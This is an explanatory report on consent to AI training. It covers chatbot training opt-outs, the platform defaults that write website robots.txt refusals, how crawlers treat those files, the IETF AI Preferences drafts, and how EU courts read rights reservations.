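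Some people don't change the training setting because they don't trust it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant read descriptions of four out of nine privacy controls and rated how each one would change their willingness to use a chatbot. Of those shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one when seeking emotional support from a chatbot, or about 22 people if the researchers distributed the controls evenly. Of those shown an option to delete a conversation, 46% had used it. The training opt-out ranked eighth out of nine for willingness and last for how protected people felt.

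Kwesi and colleagues describe the opt-out as reducing willingness, but they measured it against the delete option. The odds of a higher willingness rating were about 70% lower for the training opt-out than for deletion, which doesn't show that people would rather have a chatbot with no opt-out. Participants' comments are more useful. Several didn't know what training involved, and one wondered whether it changed "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Reading about the control gave others a new worry. About a third of all participants doubted that privacy controls work as promised, and one in six thought that no control offers real protection. Someone who thinks this may object strongly to training and still see no point in opening the settings menu.

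Developers don't always need to treat an unchanged setting as consent. In Europe, Google trains on text chats on the basis of "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use data without consent if the use is necessary and doesn't override people's rights. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on the same ground. The setting then gives users a way to object, and the company doesn't have to interpret silence. But if a developer relied on this ground and also cited a low opt-out rate as proof that its users approve, it would be making a claim that its legal argument neither needs nor supports.

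### The case for opt-out

Developers argue that training on real conversations benefits everyone. OpenAI says it makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says it also makes its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, argues that more varied conversations help Copilot serve regional languages and cultures. An opt-in rule does pose a real difficulty, because Ruth gets the improved model whether or not her own chats contributed to it. Even people who are happy to contribute might never bother to opt in. Those who did might be unusual, and the model would learn mostly from them.

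The other half of the case is that refusing is easy. When Microsoft introduced its opt-out, it promised clear notices and at least 15 days' warning before training began. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* summed this up as "we will always ask first". A notice gives people a fair chance to refuse, but the company trains on the chats of everyone who doesn't reply, which isn't what most people mean by asking. The settings are easy to use for someone who looks for them. The students in the first session of Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study had the control a few clicks away, but were busy with their work.

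The developers' exceptions weaken their argument. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' chats by default, although office conversations would presumably improve the models for everyone too. Google doesn't train on recordings of users' voices unless they switch that on, and in November 2024 its activity setting was off by default for users under 18. So the companies ask first when the customer has bargaining power or the data seem especially sensitive. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system and want lawmakers to require opt-in for all users. That would keep out the chats of some people who don't mind training, and DuckDuckGo's figures suggest there could be many of them.

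### Which banner findings carry over

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varied the design of a real training setting, so the banner experiments are the best evidence on how design affects the choice. They mainly found that small amounts of effort stop many people from refusing. This very probably applies to training settings too, because a switch inside a settings menu is harder to reach than a button on a banner's second screen, and no banner points to it.

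But the effort also achieves more, because a person who turns off training does it once for all her later chats, while one who refuses cookies has to do it again on the next site. In the American banner experiment, most people cared more about saving a click than about the answer, but each click there covered only one website. People with mild preferences may be more willing to act on a question that comes up once, if someone asks them. The main complaint about banners, that they waste minutes every week, hardly applies to a question asked once. But banners have also taught people to press "accept" to get rid of a box, and people probably do the same with the training question, especially when it arrives inside an update to a company's terms.

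A single answer may suit chats less well than browsing, where people's choices depended little on the site. Chats with the same assistant can range from a recipe to a marriage in trouble, and in DuckDuckGo's survey 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague or doctor. Christakis argues that this is the main difference from search engines, where a query reveals a topic and little else. Kwesi and colleagues found that people rated the controls similarly whether the conversation was about anxiety, depression or a relationship, but all three topics are sensitive, so people may still feel differently about a recipe.

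Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, and incognito chats in Claude, let users refuse training for a single conversation. Anthropic excludes incognito chats from training even when the main setting is on, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Developers could learn from these choices which kinds of use people want to keep private. But users have to think of opening one before they start typing, and they don't always know then where the conversation will go.

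Opting out can also change what people write. One student in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study stopped removing personal details from his messages afterward, because he trusted the promise not to train on them. If he later rated a reply, the whole conversation could become training data, including those details.

Wrongly training on a user's chats is also harder to correct than wrongly leaving them out. King and colleagues point out that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data on a model. A developer that leaves out a willing user's chats can ask her again next year, but it has no practical way to remove an unwilling user's chats from a model already trained on them.

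## Who decides a website's opt-out from AI training?

A chatbot's training setting covers one person's chats. The equivalent for a website is a line in its robots.txt file, which covers everything on the site, whoever made it. Ruth typed her three lines herself, but most site owners don't write the file, because a company that supplies part of their website writes it for them.

### Who writes the file

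A site owner who runs her own web server can write robots.txt by hand or paste in lines someone else drafted, such as the two lines refusing AI training that the Czech industry group SPIR publishes. More often, a program generates the file. The program may belong to the content management system (the software for writing and publishing pages), the platform that runs an online shop, the company that hosts the site, or a delivery network, whose servers stand between a website and its visitors.

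These suppliers have made different choices for their customers. *Read, cite, train*, an announcement from the app-building software company GoodBarber, concedes that the file the company generated had allowed every AI crawler and that customers "never had a say". They can now choose. Maho, a program for running online shops, opts shops out of AI training unless the shopkeeper changes the setting, and its makers call this the policy "most merchants want". The WordPress plugin *AI Content Signals* writes nothing until the site's owner turns it on.

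Even an owner who makes a choice may not control its wording for long. According to Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting*, customers of this large delivery network can turn on a managed file that disallows eight AI crawlers. Cloudflare puts its lines above the owner's own, or creates a file if the site has none. It has since begun testing another signal, about what crawlers may store and reuse, and has set a value for every customer who had the managed file on. Those customers had chosen to refuse training, and their files now also include a signal about excerpts and links.

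The person who made the content, like Ruth when a client publishes her photographs, may have no part in deciding whether a website opts out of AI training. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, points out that website owners are often not the rightholders.

### Rising refusals

Researchers documented the rise in opt-outs before they studied who had written them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open collections of AI training text, using archived copies to track each site's robots.txt from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in those collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the tracked crawlers, most of which were run by AI developers. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose in a year from under 3% to between 20%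 and 33%. Most of the change came soon after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could use to refuse them.

Many of these refusals probably covered less than intended. Of the sites that blocked at least one of the organisations' crawlers, 91.5% blocked OpenAI's but only 52.2% blocked Meta's. On 4.5% of websites, the robots.txt file refused crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't use but didn't refuse ClaudeBot, the one it says it does use. Longpre and colleagues suspect that site owners either don't know about the less famous crawlers or can't keep the list up to date.

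The rise didn't continue at that pace. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites until October 2024. The share of sites blocking AI crawlers levelled off at 12–14% among the very largest, where it fell slightly, and at 8–10% among the rest. They estimate that the software Longpre and colleagues used to read robots.txt misread about 10% of files, often by missing refusals, so the earlier figures may be somewhat low.

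Longpre and colleagues say their audit aimed partly to measure website administrators' intentions. An archived file shows what a crawler was asked to do, but it can't by itself show that an administrator made the request.

### Sorting refusals by author

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) investigates who decides a website's opt-out from AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent releases of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for AI training. Of these, 3,445,751 were reachable. He added a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, which publishes a complete list of .sk names.

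He counted a site as opting out if it named a generative AI crawler and closed the whole site to it, or if it carried another signal or statement against AI training. A general block on all crawlers didn't count, because it might have nothing to do with AI. Then he sorted each robots.txt file by its likely author:

- If the file matched the template of a company that writes the refusal unless the customer changes it, he called it a vendor default.
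- If it matched a template whose refusal the customer has to switch on, he called it a vendor option.
- If it matched no template but was identical, byte for byte, to the file of another site that opts out, he called it a shared file, probably from a plugin or a copied list.
- He treated everything else as an individual file.

Lawenda determined what each template does from the companies' help pages, archived copies and the files themselves. He identified each platform's shops by parts of the file other than the refusal, such as the addresses of the shopping cart and the product filters, because searching for the refusal would have found only the shops that refuse.

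Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The next table shows how common each company's setting is among its own customers.

| Company | If the owner does nothing | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
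| IdoSell, Polish shop platform | AI crawlers refused | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech shop platform | AI training refused | 60.3% of Czech, 62.4% of Slovak and 67.0% of Hungarian shops |
| Cloudflare's managed file | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, website builder | No refusal | 0.19% |

The companies have different customers, and the defaults weren't randomly assigned. But if the default didn't cause the gap, shopkeepers would have to be at least 28 times as hostile to AI training as Squarespace's and Cloudflare's customers, and nothing else in the data suggests that they are.

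Lawenda calls the result delegated consent, meaning a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. The name fits the arrangement, though the signals he studied are refusals.

### One release by Shoptet

The clearest case of a platform making this decision is Shoptet. Its shops carry the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, which allows search engines to index the shop and refuses AI training. Lawenda compared archived files from 25 shops and found that 23 lacked the line in captures from 7 to 18 August 2026 but had it in captures from 4 to 17 September. The timing indicates a change by Shoptet rather than separate decisions by 23 shopkeepers. Shoptet's help pages describe settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and the defaults produce this line. A trial shop opened in November had the same values already selected.

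That one template produces 78% of all the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Without it, assuming none of its shops would have opted out on their own, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. When Lawenda allowed for the platform behind each site, the gap between the Czech and German rates shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the Slovak gap from 2.36 to 0.38. Without that adjustment, a researcher who compared the countries in October 2026 might have concluded that Czechs and Slovaks are unusually wary of AI. The adjustment slightly overstates the platform's effect, because a shop that replaced Shoptet's file with its own can no longer be identified as a Shoptet customer.

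A Shoptet shopkeeper can refuse without doing anything, so an AI developer learns almost nothing about her from the line. The roughly 1% of files that permit every use, including training, are more informative because the shopkeeper (or somebody working for her) had to change the setting. More than a third of the shops have no such line, and Lawenda doesn't explain why. So many owners probably didn't clear a new setting within weeks, so perhaps the release didn't reach every shop.

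Individual files are better evidence of a decision, and they make up 42% of opt-outs in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany. However, a language model labelled 43% of a sample of them as generated by a program. After Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own name and the order in which upper and lower case appeared, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites still had an opt-out file unique to them. The model's labels look reliable for the simpler question of whether a site opts out at all, since they matched Lawenda's classification on 299 of 300 sites.

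### Refusals missing from Common Crawl's lists

The 78% and 71% come from Common Crawl's lists, which leave out many of the site owners who refuse most deliberately. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely enters the archive or appears on a list of domains taken from it. The Slovak registry sample shows how much this omission matters.

| Slovak sites | Reachable | Opt-out names CCBot | Opt-out doesn't name CCBot | All opt-outs |
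|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Common Crawl's list | 2,010 | 0.35% | 2.59% | 2.94% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 2.75% | 2.03% | 4.78% |
| Whole sample | 7,787 | 2.13% | 2.17% | 4.30% |

Nearly all of the difference between refusal rates on and off the list comes from refusals that mention CCBot. Other refusals are about equally common in both groups. The list therefore gives a rate of 2.94%, about a third lower than the registry's 4.30%.

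The opt-outs missing from Common Crawl also tend to be set by different parties. In the registry sample, vendor defaults account for 30% of opt-outs rather than 71%, and individual files for 47% rather than 22%. Cloudflare's managed file, which a site owner has to switch on, blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the sample that used it were missing from Common Crawl's list. Studying opt-outs through Common Crawl therefore makes them look rarer and more automatic than they are. For Slovakia, the best estimate is that platforms set somewhat under a third of opt-outs by default. The Czech figure is probably too high as well, but the Czech registry doesn't publish its list, so the size of the error is unknown.

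### Popular sites refuse more often

Lawenda also compared ordinary sites with those on Tranco, a ranking of the world's most popular domains. Ranked sites make up about 1% of each country's web, but they opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Among the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Longpre and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, with restrictive files on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most training text and on 3.4% of a random sample. Blocking also becomes less common further down the popularity rankings. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million.

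Large sites may opt out more often because they have staff who know about crawlers and can edit robots.txt, or because they have more to lose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites. Unlike a shop, which publishes text to sell other things, a newspaper sells the text itself. Lawenda found that the gap between large and small sites persists when he allows for platform and country, but he did not measure sites' resources or their owners' wishes. He notes that owners of small sites may leave the file alone because they want AI search to find them.

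In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 software startups in October 2026. Eighteen of the startups (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, and 82.1% named no AI crawler at all. Of the 98 files that named GPTBot, only 11 blocked it. The researchers sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, but that seems unlikely to have affected a count of lines in public files.

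A large publisher may also block AI crawlers because it wants to be paid. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites lifted their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its rivals'. These owners did make a decision, but it was about price as much as about whether a model should learn from their pages.

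### What artists wanted and what they could do

If popular sites opt out because they know how, people who know less may want to opt out but be unable to. Liu and colleagues tested this by surveying artists who share their work online and have strong reasons to care. They recruited 203 through professional networks. Two-thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% earned money from their art. More than 97% said they would want to use a tool that blocked AI companies from scraping their sites.

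Of the artists surveyed, 59% (119 people) had never heard of robots.txt. Nearly all of them understood it after reading a short explanation, and 75% of those who understood said they were likely or very likely to adopt it. Another 38 artists had their own websites and already knew about the file. Twenty-seven of them had not used it against AI companies, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over its contents.

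The 75% is probably too high for artists in general. The explanation described robots.txt as "an easy way for artists to protect their work", although it also warned that some companies ignore it. The sample was also unusually committed. About 120 of the 203 already used Glaze, software that alters an image to make its style harder for AI to imitate, and two of the paper's authors had helped to create it.

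Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American professional associations. Most used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix allowed artists to edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Carbonmade blocked GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers. Squarespace offered a single switch against AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on.

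Lawenda found the same setting turned on at only 0.19% of Squarespace's sites in his five countries, so the artists, at 17%, were about 90 times as likely to use it. The two groups differ in country and year as well as occupation, but the gap suggests that people with a strong preference act on it more often. Most of them still don't use the switch. If 75 of every 100 artists on Squarespace would rather refuse, and all 17 who turned on the switch are among them, then 58 of the 83 who left it alone, or about 70%, would also rather refuse. An AI developer who took the untouched switch as permission would be wrong about most of those 83, even if the survey's 75% is a good deal too high.

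### How the crawlers behaved

Of the artists who hadn't known about robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Liu and colleagues tested this with two websites, one that refused all crawlers with a general rule and one that refused each AI crawler by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider read it and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading it.

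The researchers then asked AI assistants to open the pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and stayed out. But ChatGPT also hosts apps from other companies, and the researchers got 23 separate crawlers from these apps to visit. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. So the artists were too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers, but their view of the smaller assistants was about right. The tests used two small sites, so they can't show how a crawler treats a site with valuable content, and companies have changed their policies since. OpenAI, for instance, now says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

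Some site owners block crawlers at the server or through a delivery network rather than rely on a request. Liu and colleagues estimate that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names this way. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named them in robots.txt. Lawenda acknowledges that his counts miss such blocks too. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want such a block.

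### Protecting people or speaking for them

Platform defaults look quite good compared with the artists' results. People who want to refuse training often don't know the file exists or can't edit it, and a default opts them out. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than mistaken training, since a shopkeeper who would have welcomed training can change the setting later.

The other interpretation is that Shoptet decided for tens of thousands of people without asking them. Advertisers raised the same objection to Do Not Track when a browser switched it on by default. But a platform that writes no refusal, like GoodBarber, also decides for its customers, because their sites then allow every crawler.

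How often a default matches what users want depends on who uses the platform. Carbonmade hosts portfolios, so if about three-quarters of artists would refuse AI training, its default of refusing matches what most of its customers want. The evidence for shops is thin. Few shopping sites refuse when they have to act, but the artists' case shows that this is weak evidence of what owners want. Lawenda read each template, which shows only what the company preselected, and didn't ask any shopkeepers whether they knew about the setting or agreed with it. The 1% of Shoptet shops that chose to permit everything may be the only ones whose owners objected to the default, or the only ones whose owners noticed it.

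The effect of a default also depends on which uses it refuses. Shoptet's default line refuses training, allows search and states no preference about AI assistants, so a shopkeeper who has never seen it probably loses nothing she would miss. IdoSell's robots.txt blocks AI robots until the merchant changes a setting. If that also blocks the crawlers that supply AI assistants' answers, some shops may be losing customers because of a setting they don't know about. Maho allows assistants by default so that its merchants don't lose customers this way.

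Lawenda compares three designs. A default with a clear notice protects the most sites. Leaving the file alone respects the owner's freedom but produces very few refusals, since most owners never act. A question during sign-up, like Cloudflare's, gives the best evidence of what the owner wants. Only this design lets an AI developer distinguish an owner who refused from one who never thought about it, and answering takes a few seconds, once. Courts haven't settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own refusal, and a recorded answer would make that question less important.

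A question about AI training at sign-up still goes to whoever opens the account. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, lifted its block on OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and its owner had signed a deal with OpenAI. The company could choose for the whole site, although volunteers had written the answers.

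## What can a website's opt-out say, and how does the law read it?

In a comment at the top of her robots.txt, Ruth asks companies not to train on her photographs. No other line states what she wants, and crawlers skip this one. The lines they do read contain only a request for one program, GPTBot, to stay off her site.

### Visitors and purposes

A robots.txt rule specifies only a crawler and a path, so Ruth can't use one to say that anyone may index her portfolio but no one may train on it. She has to list crawlers by name, which works only if each company uses separate crawlers for separate purposes. A company she blocks also can't tell from the rule whether she objects to AI training or to the cost of serving its crawler.

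Google worked around the robots.txt format by using a name, `Google-Extended`, that belongs to no crawler. It treats a rule addressed to that name as a choice about its AI models. The shared opt-out that four AI companies backed in October 2026 works similarly. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* describes it as a group of robots.txt rules that governs how companies use content, not whether their bots may visit. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support on October 30. An Anthropic engineer told a mailing list the same afternoon that his company had started building it.

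The companies are handling the signal differently (Southern, 2026, *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*). Google, for instance, will also apply it to grounding. Microsoft is retiring its older opt-outs, two page tags called NoArchive and NoCache. According to Rijo, sites that rely on these tags will lose their opt-out on March 1, 2027 unless they switch. An owner who added a tag years ago and forgot about it will lose her opt-out even if she still wants it.

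### Formats that name purposes

Three other formats name purposes directly. Cloudflare's Content Signals add a line to robots.txt with up to three terms: `search`, `ai-train` and `ai-input`, which covers pages that a model reads in order to answer a question. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), written by a group at the W3C, has one flag for text and data mining, the legal term for automated analysis of content. The AI Preferences drafts come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt. In that order, Ruth's refusal would look like this:

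```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no

[{ "location": "/photos/*", "tdm-reservation": 1 }]

train-ai=n, search=y
```

The table draws partly on a comparison by Hutiri and colleagues.

| | Content Signals | TDMRep | IETF draft, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Whole site | Site, page or single file | Site, page or single file |
| Uses it can refuse | Search, AI input, AI training | All text and data mining | AI model training, search |
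| Can refer to conditions | No | Yes, in a linked policy | No |

TDMRep allows the most detailed terms of the three, but its flag is the bluntest signal. Ruth could use a TDMRep policy to let a museum use her pictures and ask everyone else to write to her first. But a crawler that doesn't read the policy detects only the flag, which refuses every kind of mining. A shop that set the flag to keep out AI developers would also turn away a price-comparison service. Few sites seem to use TDMRep. Revera's law firm note *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes its adoption as limited.

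### The IETF's August 2026 draft

The latest IETF draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two categories of use. AI model training means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, such as text or images. Search means using content in an application that mainly finds things and sends people to them. Results must link to the original, excerpts must help people judge whether a result is relevant, and summaries don't count as search. Permission for search includes training models that only the search application uses.

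For each category, a company that reads the statement gets a value of "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". The value is "unknown" if nobody has stated a preference. If several statements apply to the same page, a single "disallowed" makes the result "disallowed". Otherwise, a single "allowed" makes it "allowed".

Suppose Ruth's web host states `train-ai=y, search=y` for every site it runs, and Ruth adds `train-ai=n` to her photographs.

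| Use | Host's statement | Ruth's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model training | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Search | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |
| Summaries in live answers | No category | No category | No value |

Here the rule gives Ruth what she wants. But suppose the host refuses training for all its customers, and another photographer, who would be happy for a model to learn from her pictures, adds `train-ai=y`. The result is still "disallowed", so the host's default overrides her choice. She would have to persuade the host to change its line or make a separate agreement with a developer, since such an agreement can override the statement.

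The strictest-wins rule makes sense for training, where a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken permission. But it gives a platform's default the same weight as an owner's decision, and companies often can't tell the two apart. Keller and Thomson warn companies not to assume anything about where a preference came from unless something identifies the source. From a line in robots.txt, companies can infer only that it came from the server.

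Small mistakes can also turn a refusal into "unknown". If Ruth capitalises the label and writes `Train-AI=n`, software can't parse the line, and every preference in it becomes unknown. If she writes `train-ai=no`, the answer is unknown because only `y` and `n` count. A program following the IETF's rules would find no preference in the text on Shoptet's shops, `search=yes, ai-train=no`, because `ai-train` isn't an IETF label and `yes` isn't an IETF value. Developers can write software to translate between the formats. If one line contains `train-ai=n, train-ai=y`, the last value counts, not the strictest, so the result is "allowed".

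In their draft, Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should assume when a preference is unknown. This gap matters more than the rule for conflicts because very few sites carry an opt-out, as Lawenda found. The draft allows an AI developer to treat "unknown" as permission and a cautious archive to treat it as refusal.

### Why the IETF group couldn't agree

The IETF's working group originally planned to finish in August 2025. Its draft then included a category called AI use, which meant giving content to a trained model as input, as happens when an assistant opens a web page to answer a question. *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), by Open Future, the organisation that wrote the original proposal, describes two positions on this category that proved irreconcilable.

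Supporters said publishers want to control how AI systems use their pages and expect to build businesses on that control. Opponents thought the category could cover almost any software that reads a page with some AI help, including tools that make pages accessible to disabled people. Supporters answered that the preferences weren't binding, so anyone with a good reason could ignore them. Opponents didn't trust this, because a law could later make the preferences binding. They pointed to the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which includes a commitment to follow robots.txt. Open Future replies that the commitment covers only the training of those models. Open Future is right about the Code, but the opponents were worried about future laws, and the Code shows that a voluntary text file can acquire legal weight.

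On August 8, 2025, the chairs told the editors to remove AI use from the draft, because the chairs saw no path to agreement in the foreseeable future. The draft still failed its last call for objections that September. In the IETF's *AI Preferences*, slides for a meeting in Montreal, the chairs wrote that many new participants had joined since the spring and that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent before. They moved the deadline to August 2026.

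Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) records that the group then tried to define categories by what a system produces rather than by what goes into it. According to the IETF's minutes from March 2026, an "AI output" category had seemed promising in October but had since drawn criticism. Some participants feared that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results, and the group had come to understand that essentially all search now runs on AI. The chairs had removed many of the contentious terms and were trying to finish a minimal version.

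The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a disagreement over whether to add a category for live retrieval. Some participants wanted one, citing data that live retrieval is replacing ordinary search traffic and cutting visits to small publishers. Another objected that controlling what people do with information after its publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web. Participants also had difficulty defining "AI training". If the term covered only models designed to generate content, a developer could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. The April meeting preferred a broad definition that covered any AI model. The August draft defines the term more narrowly but avoids this loophole, because its definition depends on how people use the model rather than what its developer intended. A developer could therefore respect a refusal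 while training a model and breach it a year later by putting the model to a new use.

The August draft appeared in the month of the new deadline, with a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus. It will expire on February 20, 2027 unless the group replaces it. It still has no category for live answers, the use that divided the group. The companion draft, on how to attach preferences to web pages, had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. The four AI companies announced their shared opt-out before the group had agreed on a standard.

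### Checking consent when someone uses the model

Even a finished standard of this kind would record only yes or no for each use. Ruth might be happy for a model to learn from her landscapes as long as nobody used it to imitate her style in advertisements. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a system that would check conditions like that whenever a user asks the model to generate something.

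In one design, an AI agent picks out the works and people named in a user's request. A second agent looks them up in a registry, where rights holders have recorded conditions that they can change, withdraw or limit in time. In one example, a user asks for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with the voice of the singer Grimes. The registry lets people combine Grimes's voice with their own new material but not with other people's songs, so the system refuses and suggests how to change the request. The system would also have refused because "Rolling in the Deep" isn't in the registry, and the design doesn't allow a use without recorded permission.

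The model has already been trained, which limits what the registry can do. The registry can control requests that name a work or an artist, but a user who asks for "a moody black-and-white portrait" names neither, and the model still draws on everything it has learned, which may include Ruth's photographs. If Grimes withdrew her permission, the system could refuse requests for her voice but couldn't remove what the model had learned from her recordings. Hutiri and colleagues accept that nobody can give consent for a whole genre, but they still want rights holders to have a say over training.

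They also concede that well-known artists would benefit most, that co-owners of a song may disagree, and that somebody would have to run the registry. Sony owns one of the world's largest record companies, which already keeps track of its rights. A photographer with thousands of pictures would find that much harder. The proposal is most convincing as a supplement to a training opt-out, for cases where users ask for a particular artist's style or voice. Many artists object strongly to that use, and copyright often doesn't prevent it.

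### Rights reservation in EU law

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightholders haven't reserved their rights. Mining covers any automated technique for analysing text and data to find such things as patterns and trends. Article 4(3), as quoted in Gauci (2025), *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, requires rightholders to reserve their rights "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner". For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Rightholders can't opt out of the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3.

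The EU's AI Act builds on this rule by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

Article 4 therefore lets a developer mine a site without the owner's permission until she opts out. Under this rule, her silence does not count as consent.

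The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how the mining exception applies to AI. Its first generative AI case is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian operator of news sites complains that Google trained on its articles and reproduced them through the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thinks the Court should decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, but he adds that the exception permits training as a rule (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. He also cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

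Szpunar gives a publisher's silence a different effect when a chatbot retrieves articles to answer a question. Google argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them, but Szpunar rejects that argument (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). He thinks a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but may infringe the publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if it copies the wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. If the Court agrees, an open website will be available for training, but chatbots won't have an implied license to reuse its articles in their answers. Publishers would then have the most legal protection against this second use, which the IETF's vocabulary can't yet describe.

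Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts the opinion's assumption that publishers can bargain, and writes that no competition authority has found that they can. If he is right, some publishers will leave their pages open because they need the readers Google sends them. That choice would then be about as informative about what they want as a reader's consent on a "pay or okay" banner.

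### Whether an ordinary sentence counts

Anyone who reads the comment in Ruth's robots.txt will understand it, but the example the directive gives is a machine-readable reservation. In *Kneschke v LAION*, German courts considered whether ordinary prose counts as one. LAION, a non-profit, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures from a photo agency's website, whose terms of use banned automated programs in plain English.

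Hamburg's regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that the research exception covered LAION's copying, so no reservation could have stopped it. The court added, without having to decide the point, that a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable. Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025, finding that he had not shown that software could have interpreted the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal on September 3, 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Streit um KI-Datensatz*, 2026), and is due to rule on December 17 (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

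Szpunar's view is similar to the higher court's. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar names robots.txt and `Google-Extended` as suitable ways to refuse, and accepts that terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. The same opt-out sentence could therefore have failed in 2021 and succeed now, because language models can easily read terms of use. Simple crawlers don't contain such models, but a company that builds language models would have a weak case for claiming it can't read the terms.

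They have a better argument about reliability. Terms of use can be on any page and in any language, and they often forbid "automated access" or "commercial use" without mentioning AI, so someone has to decide whether that amounts to refusing mining. Ruth's comment mentions training explicitly, but the robots.txt standard tells crawlers to skip comments, so a court might find it inappropriate for that reason instead. If prose does count, site owners could state conditions that yes-or-no formats can't express, and courts would have to interpret them.

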